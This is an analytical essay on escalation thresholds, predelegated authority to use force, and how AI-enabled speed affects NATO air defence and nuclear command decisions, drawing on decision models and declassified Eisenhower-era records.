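# Escalation thresholds and predelegated command authority in AI-enabled warfare

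## Who may order force, and how long they have

An escalation threshold is a limit on effects, targets, weapons or territory that, if crossed, a party treats as changing the kind of conflict. Predelegation means that a superior authorizes a subordinate in advance to use force under stated conditions without asking again. Governments have had to consider both since weapons became able to arrive before a cabinet could meet. Algorithmic warfare, in which automated, autonomous and AI-based systems take over tasks people used to do, makes the problem harder, especially for alliances. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, recommends that NATO settle its response triggers and predelegate authority for cases where time is short.

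An incident in October 2026 shows what such authority is for. Two jet-powered attack drones crossed the Black Sea and entered NATO airspace. Minutes later Romanian F-16s shot them down with air-to-air missiles, and the wreckage fell into the water, according to Vesti.bg's *„Няма безопасно убежище“*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by Newsweek. In those minutes somebody had to judge what the objects were and whether the rules allowed a shot. That can be difficult because NATO says its air defence forces also help civilian aircraft that have lost contact with air traffic control, and a silent object on radar may be one of these or an attack drone.

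### What counts as escalation

Shooting down a drone over one's own waters is a use of force, but whether it is also escalation depends on how the parties see it. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation whose clients include the US Air Force, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence is not escalation unless a participant believes it has crossed such a threshold. Because thresholds depend on perception, one side may care greatly about a threshold that the other does not know about.

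Escalation can be deliberate. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because its leaders hoped for a decisive advantage, and this brought the United States into the war sooner than they had expected. Escalation can also be inadvertent, when someone acts on purpose without realising that the act crosses a threshold. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Accidental escalation comes from error or malfunction. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

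RAND gives a different remedy for each mechanism of escalation. Threats and defences can deter an enemy from escalating deliberately, but they cannot deter one who does not realise that an action is escalatory. The remedy there is to make thresholds clear. To guard against accidents, commanders rely on training, discipline and rules of engagement, which are orders that specify when, where, against what and with what force a unit may act. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and keeping a force ready to fire at once is probably one such measure. RAND also describes escalation that is both deliberate and accidental, as when a commander chooses to escalate because of a false report that the enemy has attacked. This case bears directly on air defence.

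A response trigger, which is easily confused with a threshold, is an observable condition, agreed beforehand, that permits or requires a named response. For example, a trigger could be an unidentified aircraft that is flying below a given height towards a refinery and does not answer the radio. Meeting that condition may not cross anyone's threshold, and a well-chosen trigger lets a unit act without changing the kind of conflict. Whether the attacking drone uses AI probably makes little difference to where thresholds lie. Kunertova concludes from interviews and a workshop with experts that target, damage and casualties will continue to determine how escalatory an act appears. This is an informed judgement about wars that have not happened, though it fits RAND's older account.

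### Delegating to an officer and delegating to a machine

NATO defines command and control in terms of the authority, responsibilities and activities of military commanders (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*). Under that definition, authority always belongs to a person. When a government predelegates authority to an officer, it also lets the officer judge whether to use it. The officer can recognise when a situation fits the wording of the order but not its purpose, hold fire and ask the government for a decision. The officer can also be held accountable for the result.

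A machine has narrower authority than an officer. Commanders and engineers write down the conditions in advance, such as speed, course and radar signature, and the weapon fires when sensor readings meet them, even if the object is harmless. Forty launchers running the same program can also make the same mistake in the same minute, which forty officers are less likely to do. Officers can fail in other ways. RAND's list of causes of accidental escalation includes forces that misunderstand what national leaders intend, or understand it and do something else. Software does not act out of anger, but it does not understand intent at all.

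A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Annett (2026) argues that the first arrangement offers legal clarity and control over escalation, while the second allows decisions to keep up with the machine's pace. Her opinion essay from the US National Defense University, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that commanders switch between the two as tempo and risk change. Some weapons may already operate under neither arrangement. Trabucco and Larsen cite reports that Ukraine has used its Saker Scout drone in a fully autonomous mode.

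A decision-support system is software that gathers data, ranks targets or proposes actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is Israel's Gospel, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions. Trabucco and Larsen see a risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting what the computer proposes, and of supervisors receiving more data than they can process. A person who has five seconds to approve a proposal formally makes the decision but has little time to assess it.

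The rank of the person who decides and the degree of automation are separate choices. A defence minister could insist on approving every shot that a decision-support system recommends. A government could also predelegate authority to fire to a major, who then switches a battery to automatic, so that no person chooses the particular target.

### How allies decide

Individual countries own their fighters, ships and missile batteries, but NATO defends the alliance's airspace by linking national and allied sensors, command posts and weapons in one system under the authority of its senior operational commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). His headquarters, SHAPE, heads nine operational commands, according to NATO. Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany runs air defence day and night through operations centres at Torrejón in Spain, Uedem in Germany and Bodø in Norway, which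 together monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day. The responsible centre decides which base sends up aircraft to intercept, according to NATO, and no ambassador takes part in that decision.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, sits above SACEUR and acts by consensus of all 32 allies. At a press conference in December 2026, Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said allies still had no consensus after years of debate on shooting down Russian drones or missiles over Ukraine (News, *NATO chief says no consensus on shooting down Russian drones*, 2026). He also said SACEUR had authorised the forward deployment of an AWACS radar aircraft after incidents in Poland. SACEUR could move the aircraft on his own authority, but a policy of firing across the border would need every ally's agreement.

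Accounts differ on who may give the order to fire over allied territory. NATO (2025) states, in the air and missile defence policy its defence ministers endorsed that February, that allies permanently assign the alliance their national authority to defend. Ana Birchall, a former deputy prime minister of Romania, argues that in peacetime each state still decides whether to use force in its own airspace, so NATO has to work with a patchwork of procedures. Her argument, from a Newsweek opinion article, is taken here from a summary in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, *OTKRIVENA VELIKA SLABOST NATO-a!* Both descriptions may be right if SACEUR's chain of command directs the aircraft and each national government decides whether to fire.

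Governments can also attach national caveats, which restrict how an allied commander may use their forces. In June 2026, according to European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026), NATO countries wanted to give SACEUR more freedom to shoot down drones before their July summit in Ankara.

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the mutual defence clause, obliges every ally to assist one that has suffered an armed attack, but only with "such action as it deems necessary", which may not include force. It therefore doesn't guarantee a military response in the minutes available. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* gives two conditions: an armed attack has taken place, which allies assess case by case, and the attacked ally requests or consents to collective action. The treaty prescribes no procedure for triggering the obligation. Some countries may need parliamentary approval before they send troops abroad,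 which Article 11 allows for. The wording is vague because, when the treaty was drafted in the late 1940s, European negotiators wanted an automatic American deployment and the United States declined to promise one.

A drone crossing the border does not by itself bring allies into a war. The attacked country can defend itself without waiting for the Council, because the United Nations Charter recognises its right to self-defence.

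### A time budget

The decision window is the time between detecting a possible attack and the last moment a response can still work. Flight time sets its upper limit. The figures below calculate flight time as distance divided by speed, using round speeds of 180 km/h for a slow propeller-driven drone and 800 km/h for a cruise missile.

| Warning distance | Drone at 180 km/h | Cruise missile at 800 km/h |
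|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 8 min 20 s | 1 min 53 s |
| 50 km | 16 min 40 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 200 km | 66 min 40 s | 15 min |

Fifty kilometres of warning thus gives about 17 minutes against the drone and under 4 against the missile. Not all of that is available for deciding. If *d* is the warning distance in kilometres and *v* the speed in km/h, the window in minutes is

*W* = 60*d*/*v* − *t*₁ − *t*₂

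where *t*₁ is the time it takes to identify the object and *t*₂ the time from the order to the interception. Suppose, for illustration, one minute for *t*₁ and two for *t*₂. At 50 km the drone then leaves 13 minutes 40 seconds for the decision and the cruise missile leaves 45 seconds.

If it takes ten minutes to find a minister, explain the situation and get an answer, the order comes with three and a half minutes to spare against the slow drone, but more than nine minutes too late against the missile. A jet-powered drone like those over the Black Sea leaves less time than the slow one.

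The Council decides much more slowly. According to NATO, it met less than 24 hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It determined on 2 October that Article 5 covered the attacks, and allies agreed on eight supporting measures on 4 October. To allow a full day for consultation, sensors would have to detect the slow drone 4,320 km away and the cruise missile 19,200 km away, nearly half the circumference of the Earth. The comparison is a little unfair to the Council, because in 2001 the attack was over, investigators still had to establish where it had come from, and ambassadors did not have to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. NATO says the Council would meet immediately after an armed attack. Even so, a body of 32 governments cannot plausibly rule on single interceptions and can only decide beforehand who will.

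Birchall observes, in the article that Kurir summarises, that a pilot may have seconds to judge whether an object is dangerous, while intelligence services may need hours or days to find out who launched it. She would therefore tie advance authority to what can be observed at the time: the object's behaviour and path, its distance from protected sites and the danger to civilians. An interception can go ahead on that basis, but a strike on whoever sent the drone must wait until they have been identified.

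### What AI does to the window

AI shortens the time available to decide mainly by helping the attacker. Kunertova expects it to speed up cycles of sensing and engagement and to coordinate large numbers of dispersed machines, including swarms. RAND made the general point in 2008 that technology enabling a force to fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster.

The number of drones may be the harder problem. According to Vesti.bg, Newsweek asked NATO's air commanders what would happen if two drones became 20 or 200. The slow drone in the earlier example, 50 km away, takes 1,000 seconds to arrive. If one officer approves each shot in turn, that allows 500 seconds per drone for two drones, 50 for 20, and 5 for 200, before subtracting time for identification or interception. Ukraine faced 999 drones in one day earlier in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds,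 and attackers do not space them evenly. At such rates, the practical choice is between approving a whole group at once and putting the human on the loop.

AI may give defenders more time. NATO wants to track threats early in their flight to leave more time to respond, and it names AI as one possible way to fuse data from many sensors. Trabucco and Larsen count faster integration of intelligence among the main benefits of decision support. In the illustrative budget above, software that cut identification from 60 seconds to 15 would double the cruise-missile window from 45 seconds to 90, which would help an officer at a console but not a minister. Moving first detection from 50 km to 200 km would extend the same window to 12 minutes, just enough for the ten-minute call. But much of that gain depends on where the sensors are, for instance on aircraft or in orbit, and software can only make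 better use of what they pick up.

Sorting data faster also helps less if the officer has to spend the time saved checking the result. Kunertova warns that noisy data can increase commanders' uncertainty, and that staff may struggle to tell enemy interference from a system failure. An officer who distrusts the display will want a second source, but trusting it too readily leads to quick decisions based on the software's errors.

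Allies have to weigh the risk of deciding too late against the risk of deciding wrongly. In the first case, decision paralysis, those with authority have not decided when the window closes, and the drone reaches the refinery while a duty officer is still on the telephone to the capital. In the second, the officer or the machine fires within the window and under valid authority, but hits an airliner with a broken radio, or answers a stray drone with a strike that the other side takes for the start of a war. More consultation lowers the risk of error but adds delay. Predelegation reduces the delay, but much then depends on how well the people who drafted it foresaw the situation that arises.

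## What theory says about delegating the decision in advance

A government that predelegates authority accepts more mistaken shots in return for fewer late ones. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are real, how often a minister can answer in time, and how much harm each kind of failure does. A short decision model shows how these quantities combine. All numbers in the model and in the calculations that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real air defence system.

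### When delegation pays

Suppose an alarm sounds, and the attack is real with probability *p*. The government can require the commander to consult it before firing. Consultation finishes within the decision window with probability *q*, and if it does not, nobody fires. Or the government can leave the decision to the commander, who in this model always answers a real attack in time. The commander fires on a false alarm with probability *f*, while a consulted government does so with a lower probability *g*. Let *L* be the loss from an unanswered attack and *M* the loss from a mistaken response.

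With delegation, losses come only from false alarms, and the expected loss per alarm is (1 − *p*)*fM*. With consultation, an attack goes unanswered when the talks run over, which costs *p*(1 − *q*)*L* on average. The government also approves some mistaken shots, though only when the talks finish in time, and this adds (1 − *p*)*qgM*. Delegation therefore has the lower expected loss if

*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(*f* − *qg*)*M*

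The left side is the expected loss from attacks that would go unanswered because of consultation, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra mistakes that delegation causes.

If *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2, *g* = 0.05 and *L* = 100, the left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7. The right side is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.015) × *M*, or 0.1665*M*, so the two are equal when *M* is about 42. If the harm from letting an armed drone reach a refinery is 100, the harm from shooting down a harmless one over one's own waters is probably much less than 42. A missile strike on a launch site in another country, in response to an attack that never happened, could start a war and cause harm many times greater than *L*. With these numbers, a government should let the commander shoot down the drone but keep the decision to strike for itself. Interception can also cause great harm if the object turns out to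 be an airliner, so a weapon's defensive purpose is not enough to justify delegating its use.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Assumption changed | Break-even *M* |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Consultation never finishes in time | 56 |
| Consultation finishes in time nine times in ten | 7 |
| One alarm in 100 is real | 4 |
| Half of all alarms are real | 378 |
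| The commander fires on 5% of false alarms, not 20% | 222 |

Time pressure affects the break-even *M* less than the commander's error rate does. Even if consultation never succeeds, *M* rises only from 42 to 56, whereas a commander who makes a quarter as many mistakes raises it to 222. If a minister always answers in time, the left side is zero, and there is no case for delegating as long as the commander errs more often than the government. The slow drone 50 km away comes close to this case, since it leaves more than 13 minutes for a ten-minute call.

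The model optimistically assumes that the commander stops every real attack. If one in ten gets through, the break-even *M* falls to 36. The model also uses single values for *L* and *M*, on which allies may disagree. For a country under the drone's flight path *L* may be 100, but for an ally a thousand kilometres away it may be 20, which lowers the break-even *M* to about 8. The two governments can therefore accept every probability in the model and still disagree about whether to delegate.

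### How often an alarm is real

It is easy to overestimate *p*. Suppose one radar track in 1,000 is hostile, and a program that sorts tracks into hostile and harmless, called a classifier, gets 99% of each kind right. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless tracks, producing 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. An officer who knows only that the classifier is 99% accurate may think each alarm is almost certainly real.

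The same classifier's alarms are far more reliable during a raid. If half the tracks are hostile, 99% of its alarms are real. A rule that lets a battery fire on the classifier's output may therefore be sensible during a mass attack but reckless on an ordinary day.

A second sensor, also 99% accurate, would raise the 9% to about 91% if it confirmed the alarm and its errors were independent of the classifier's. Such independence is hard to achieve, because a flock of birds can fool two radars, and two programs trained on the same data will tend to fail on the same cases. The training data may also be poor. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train nuclear warning algorithms on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. The record of drone attacks is much larger, but an enemy can change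 its drones, which could make that record less useful.

A doubtful alarm can still justify a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. In Erskine's collection of policy briefs, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala argues that governments should limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and suggests calculating evasive manoeuvres as one suitable task. An unnecessary manoeuvre wastes some fuel, so *M* is small and a 9% chance of a real attack is enough to justify moving.

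Small error rates also add up over time. If a system makes a mistake on 0.1% of alarms, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 alarms is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% lowers this to just under 10%, but over 10,000 alarms the chance is again 63%.

This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but they are not if every launcher runs the same software. Suppose each of forty launchers has a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake on a given night. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fires is about 4%, and it is practically impossible that all forty do. If they share a single fault, the chance of any mistaken shot drops to 0.1%, but all forty fire when it happens. Both cases average 0.04 mistaken shots a night, but an opponent who might dismiss one stray missile as an error will probably take forty for an attack. Paul Scharre, who led the team that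 wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that officers' mistakes usually vary too much to produce such a mass failure.

An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that the number and severity of uncaught errors matter more than the error rate. A machine that makes fewer errors than an officer may therefore not be the better choice. Suppose officers are wrong about 2% of tracks and their colleagues catch nine in ten of those errors, so 0.2% of tracks lead to a mistaken shot. A machine is wrong about only 1%, but its supervisors have come to trust it and catch only half of its errors, so 0.5% lead to a mistaken shot. The machine would cause more mistaken shots despite being more accurate, and a government would not discover this by testing the machine alone.

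### Always, never and civilian control

Nuclear planners faced the same choice with far higher stakes. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off otherwise. In the model, *L* measures a failure of "always" and *M* a failure of "never", and many precautions against one make the other more likely. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) adds a third requirement, that civilians control these weapons more tightly than any others. The inequality has no term for civilian control, so it treats a correct shot by an officer whom no elected leader authorised as harmless, though few democracies would agree.

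Feaver and Geers see several advantages in predelegation. The written instructions stand in for the order a president would have given, so the officer acts legally. Leaders can make the instructions as narrow as they like and take back control once communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with building communications that survive any attack. Its weakness is that a commander who may have to act alone must hold everything needed to fire, and could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Someone must also decide how far down the authority goes and how much room for interpretation it leaves, in situations that are hard to foresee. Feaver and Geers consider the case much stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to work and may do less harm if fired without authority.

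Feaver and Geers make a similar argument about cyberattacks. Some attacks move so fast that software has to respond automatically, and it can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it. As with drones, significant retaliation has to wait until investigators know who attacked. They also doubt that leaders would accept broad predelegation in cyber conflict, since the damage seems manageable and the leaders would probably still be reachable. In the model's terms, *L* is small and *q* is high, and both weaken the case for predelegation.

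Vipin Narang, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues in IST's podcast *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* that every state hands over the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, so states differ in when they do it. He objects to treating control as fixed, either "assertive", with leaders keeping it, or "delegative". Narang (2020) writes that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. A government could therefore keep tight control in peacetime, when few alarms are real, and loosen it as an attack becomes more likely.

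Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side formally crosses an established red line. Both scholars may be right, because a crisis raises *M* along with *p*. A mistaken shot that would bring a diplomatic protest in calmer times may start a war during a crisis. Loosening control is worthwhile only if the odds that an alarm is real rise faster than the harm a mistake would do, and leaders will find both hard to estimate during a crisis.

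### Commitment and threats left to chance

Predelegation may also deter an attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped modern deterrence theory, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. An opponent who expects ministers to hesitate may gamble on a quick incursion, but that gamble is less attractive if officers already have orders to fire.

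Some threats are not believed because carrying them out would hurt the defender more than giving way. A defender that would lose 20 by giving way and 1,000 by going to war will not choose war, and the intruder knows this. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the defender lets a situation develop where war might start without anybody choosing it. Suppose the intruder would gain 10 from a successful incursion and, like the defender, lose 1,000 in a war. A risk of war of just over 1% is enough to make the incursion not worth attempting. The defender, with 20 at stake, can rationally run a risk of up to 2% if that makes the intruder withdraw. A risk between those two figures is large enough to deter the intruder and small enough for the defender to accept, so the threat is credible. Predelegated or automated forces can create such a risk, since leaders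 no longer control every step.

Leaders seem reluctant to use this method. Horowitz lists their desire to avoid tying their own hands as one reason to doubt that they would automate nuclear decisions, and cites the political scientist Dan Reiter on how states keep their freedom to stay out of wars. They have good reasons to be reluctant. When an alarm is false, the risk remains but there is no intruder to back down. Secret orders also deter nobody, because an opponent has to know about a commitment to be deterred by it. Yet if a government publishes too much, according to Feaver and Geers, it helps the enemy work out how to defeat the system. Researchers have used surveys to test whether people find an automated threat more credible than a human one.

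Successful deterrence makes alarms less reliable. If it cuts hostile tracks from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the share of the 99% classifier's alarms that are real falls from 9% to about 1%, and the break-even *M* falls to about 4. The inequality covers only what happens after an alarm, so a fair account of deterrence would add the value of the attacks it prevented. But nearly every alarm the officer on duty sees would still be false, and the officer would be following orders written for a more dangerous time.

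### Speed and the temptation to strike first

Schelling's argument depends on an opponent having time to notice the commitment and reconsider. Horowitz, a political scientist who wrote about autonomous weapons and deterrence in *When Speed Kills* (2019), considers what happens when time is short. At a meeting summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. A government that fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision may predelegate nuclear authority or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack.

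A simple calculation shows why a government might be tempted to strike first even when neither side wants war. Suppose it expects to lose *A* if it strikes first, *B* if the other side does, and nothing if neither does. It gains by striking first only if the chance of an enemy attack is greater than *A*/*B*. With *A* = 60 and *B* = 80, it would have to think the chance of an attack was more than 75%. If faster weapons raise *B* to 200, that threshold falls to 30%.

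Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this fear. Militaries want weapons that work and test them strictly, so they have reason to distrust an algorithm that might fail. War plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. Faster detection of a launch could also give leaders more time to think. He concludes that the risk depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States confident in theirs have less need to take dangerous risks with AI. In the calculation above, a secure second strike keeps *A* close to *B* because hitting first saves little.

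Horowitz says the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage for evidence to decide between these arguments. He suggests that both may hold at different times. Early in a technology's life, users expect more of it than it can do, and later they may trust it too little. In the delegation model, overconfidence leads a government to delegate too much. If it believes a system fires on 5% of false alarms when the true figure is 20%, it would delegate responses with an *M* of up to 222, although it should stop at 42.

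Competition could overcome a military's caution. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how to respond if competitors used machines that decided faster but badly. Scharre expects pressure towards an arms race in speed, though he says militaries still choose how to use the technology. A fast but bad decision is an advantage only where speed decides the outcome. Speed is probably decisive when missiles are approaching a ship, but much less so when a government is choosing whether to retaliate.

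### When both sides automate

Now suppose two automated systems respond to each other's attacks, each with *r* times the force it has just received, where *r* is fixed. After *n* responses, the force is *rⁿ* times that of the opening attack. Ten responses multiply the force about sixfold if *r* is 1.2, and shrink it to about a tenth if *r* is 0.8. If the two sides use different multiples, the exchange grows when the product of the multiples is above 1. A side that responds at 0.8 will therefore make the exchange shrink if the other responds at 1.2, since the product is 0.96, but not if the other responds at 1.3, which makes it 1.04.

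The speed of this exchange does not affect whether it grows, only how many moves pass before a person can intervene. At *r* = 1.2, the force exceeds 100 times that of the opening blow on the 26th move. Leaders have more than three weeks to stop the exchange before then if there is one move a day, but less than half a minute if there is one move a second. At *r* = 0.8, a faster exchange dies out sooner.

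The arithmetic is the same if the opening blow is an accident. Real exchanges are less regular, because magazines run out and a reply that crosses a threshold may draw a far heavier response than the one before it. The multiple may depend on speed after all if people set it or override it in a hurry. Horowitz notes that time pressure makes people fall back on quick, intuitive judgements.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the risk of a smaller war becoming a great-power war as the product of the probabilities that great powers join opposing sides, that pressure to escalate follows, and that efforts to de-escalate fail. They assign no numbers to these probabilities. But if, for example, hurried leaders failed to de-escalate 20% of the time instead of 10%, the risk of a great-power war would double even if nothing else changed. They attribute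 the containment of Cold War proxy conflicts partly to decision times of hours and to the slack between patrons and the forces they backed. AI could reduce both, though they allow that it might also help manage crises.

Scharre calls the runaway case a "flash war", after the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost a thousand points within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law attributes the crash to interacting trading algorithms. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Some stop trading in a single share, and others stop the whole market after a steep fall, as Defense One (2015) reported. Battlefields have no such safeguard, according to a summary of Scharre's article in Foreign Policy (2018).

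The comparison with markets is limited because orders to sell shares arrive in thousandths of a second, while a slow drone takes nearly 17 minutes to cover 50 km, however fast the software chose its target. A literal flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace or electronic jamming. Feaver and Geers observe that even there, operations usually go through many steps at human speed, and defenders can interrupt them at several points. A physical exchange could still happen too quickly for a cabinet that needs hours to meet.

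A stock exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through it. Nobody has that control in a war. In the two-sided model, one side can end an exchange of attacks by not responding, because the other side then has nothing to respond to. This works if the attacks began by mistake, but if the enemy is attacking on purpose, the side that stops is attacked again. A military circuit breaker, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law favours, would have to distinguish between these two cases.

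*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by the American research organisation CNA, raises a more general objection. It finds the risk from commonly voiced fears about military AI to be low, because the fears reflect outdated or exaggerated ideas of the technology or ignore the larger process through which militaries use force. Planning, rules of engagement and supervision all create stopping points between one automated reply and the next. The objection is fair for weapons that operate inside such a process, but weaker for a system designed to remove those stopping points because there is no time for them. The technology has also changed a great deal since 2018.

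### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Operators can lose control of complicated systems even without an enemy. The sociologist Charles Perrow called some of these failures "normal accidents". They happen where many parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and where the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow considered such accidents inevitable over a long enough period, though they may be rare.

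His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. A cruise missile detected 50 km away arrives in under four minutes, so a missile crew with a similar fault would have to decide long before it understood what was wrong.

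Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as the crews of US nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article about military software, this research attributes their record to a culture of learning from failure, deference to whoever knows most, and a structure that can centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. The article nonetheless finds both theories too narrow for software-intensive weapons. It also traces accidents to how militaries buy systems and develop software, and even a well-trained crew can do little about a fault that a contractor introduced years earlier.

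Research on reliable organisations is encouraging for predelegation because it suggests that authority can move down the ranks and back up again without disaster. But the aircraft carrier crews studied in that research practise together constantly under one navy's rules, while allied air defenders answer to different governments and might have to shift authority for the first time during a real attack.

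"Inevitable" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Anything with a constant chance of failure will fail eventually, as the calculation with 1,000 alarms shows, but a government needs to know whether to expect that next month or in three centuries. Scharre warns that designers often cannot predict the rate. They can still loosen the coupling so that a failure triggers fewer further events. If a battery may shoot down a drone at once but any retaliation has to wait for ministers, a false alarm wastes an interceptor missile and perhaps destroys an aircraft, but does not set off retaliation.

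### Judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war because decisions need judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, as well as the predictions that machine learning produces. The same division applies to the delegation model. A classifier can help estimate *p* and tests can measure *f*, but *L* and *M* require judgement that no sensor can supply, because they depend on what a government values and what it fears from its opponent.

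Judgement also lets people follow vague orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre gives the example of telling soldiers that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. They may not know exactly what this means, but they can work it out from the situation. He is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

However, people judge badly in a hurry. Horowitz observes that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might prevent some of them. Under predelegation, ministers can still use their judgement by weighing *L* and *M* calmly, months before an attack, and writing the result into the order. For common situations, this is probably better than waking them at night to decide. It is worse for situations they never considered, where an officer who is allowed to hold fire and ask has an advantage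 over a fixed program.

Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, questioned whether that advantage will last. She suggested that developers can train language models to be cautious and that their responses seem to reflect what is at stake in a nuclear alarm. If so, software need not follow a fixed list of conditions. That would lower *f*, perhaps by a lot, but a government would still have to decide how much harm from mistakes to accept in exchange for speed.

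A government would also have to consider how others see a machine's mistakes. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Erskine's collection, advises governments to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people, because adversaries may forgive human error more readily. If an opponent treats a machine's mistake as twice as bad as an officer's, the machine has to make fewer than half as many mistakes to be the better choice.

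## What the archives show about nuclear predelegation

American presidents began giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in 1956, and the government kept this secret for decades. Declassified records now show how officials drafted the orders and what worried them. Lack of time was one reason to delegate. In a document held by the National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government records released, a speaker says a president had three or four hours to decide in the age of bombers and about 15 minutes once missiles entered service. The speaker thought even 15 minutes was unrealistic, because a submarine could attack without warning.

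### How Eisenhower drafted the authority

President Eisenhower's 1956 security policy reserved to him any decision to authorise nuclear use in advance (paragraph reproduced in Wellerstein, 2020, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*). That April he used this power to let officers fire nuclear weapons, under set conditions, at aircraft attacking the United States. From 1957 the weapons included the Genie, an unguided nuclear-armed rocket carried by American interceptors.

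On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation, which added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, analysed it the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. A week before the approval, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, had advised the secretary of state to accept predelegation to the head of Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, in case an attack cut off the president. A draft from February 1957, summarised in President and the Bomb's *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed against military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

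None of this took effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. He did so in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive, and revisions continued until May 1960, so writing the instructions took more than two years in all.

They had particular trouble defining an attack. A draft of August 1958 described it as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces. Lay noticed that the draft's examples were looser than this definition, since a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged would count. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union, China or their allies. Lay asked whether, during a war in the Middle East, it might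 belong to a country there. He also saw a problem in letting commanders strike every part of an attacking force, including those on Soviet or Chinese territory, because with long-range weapons such a defence could amount to retaliation.

Eisenhower was also uneasy. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a meeting in December 1958 at which he imagined an enemy submarine putting two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He wondered whether the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. Eisenhower recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to inflate into a major attack on the fleet. His officials answered that the paper under discussion set out only principles, and that he would approve separate instructions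 for each commander. He kept the paper to study it further.

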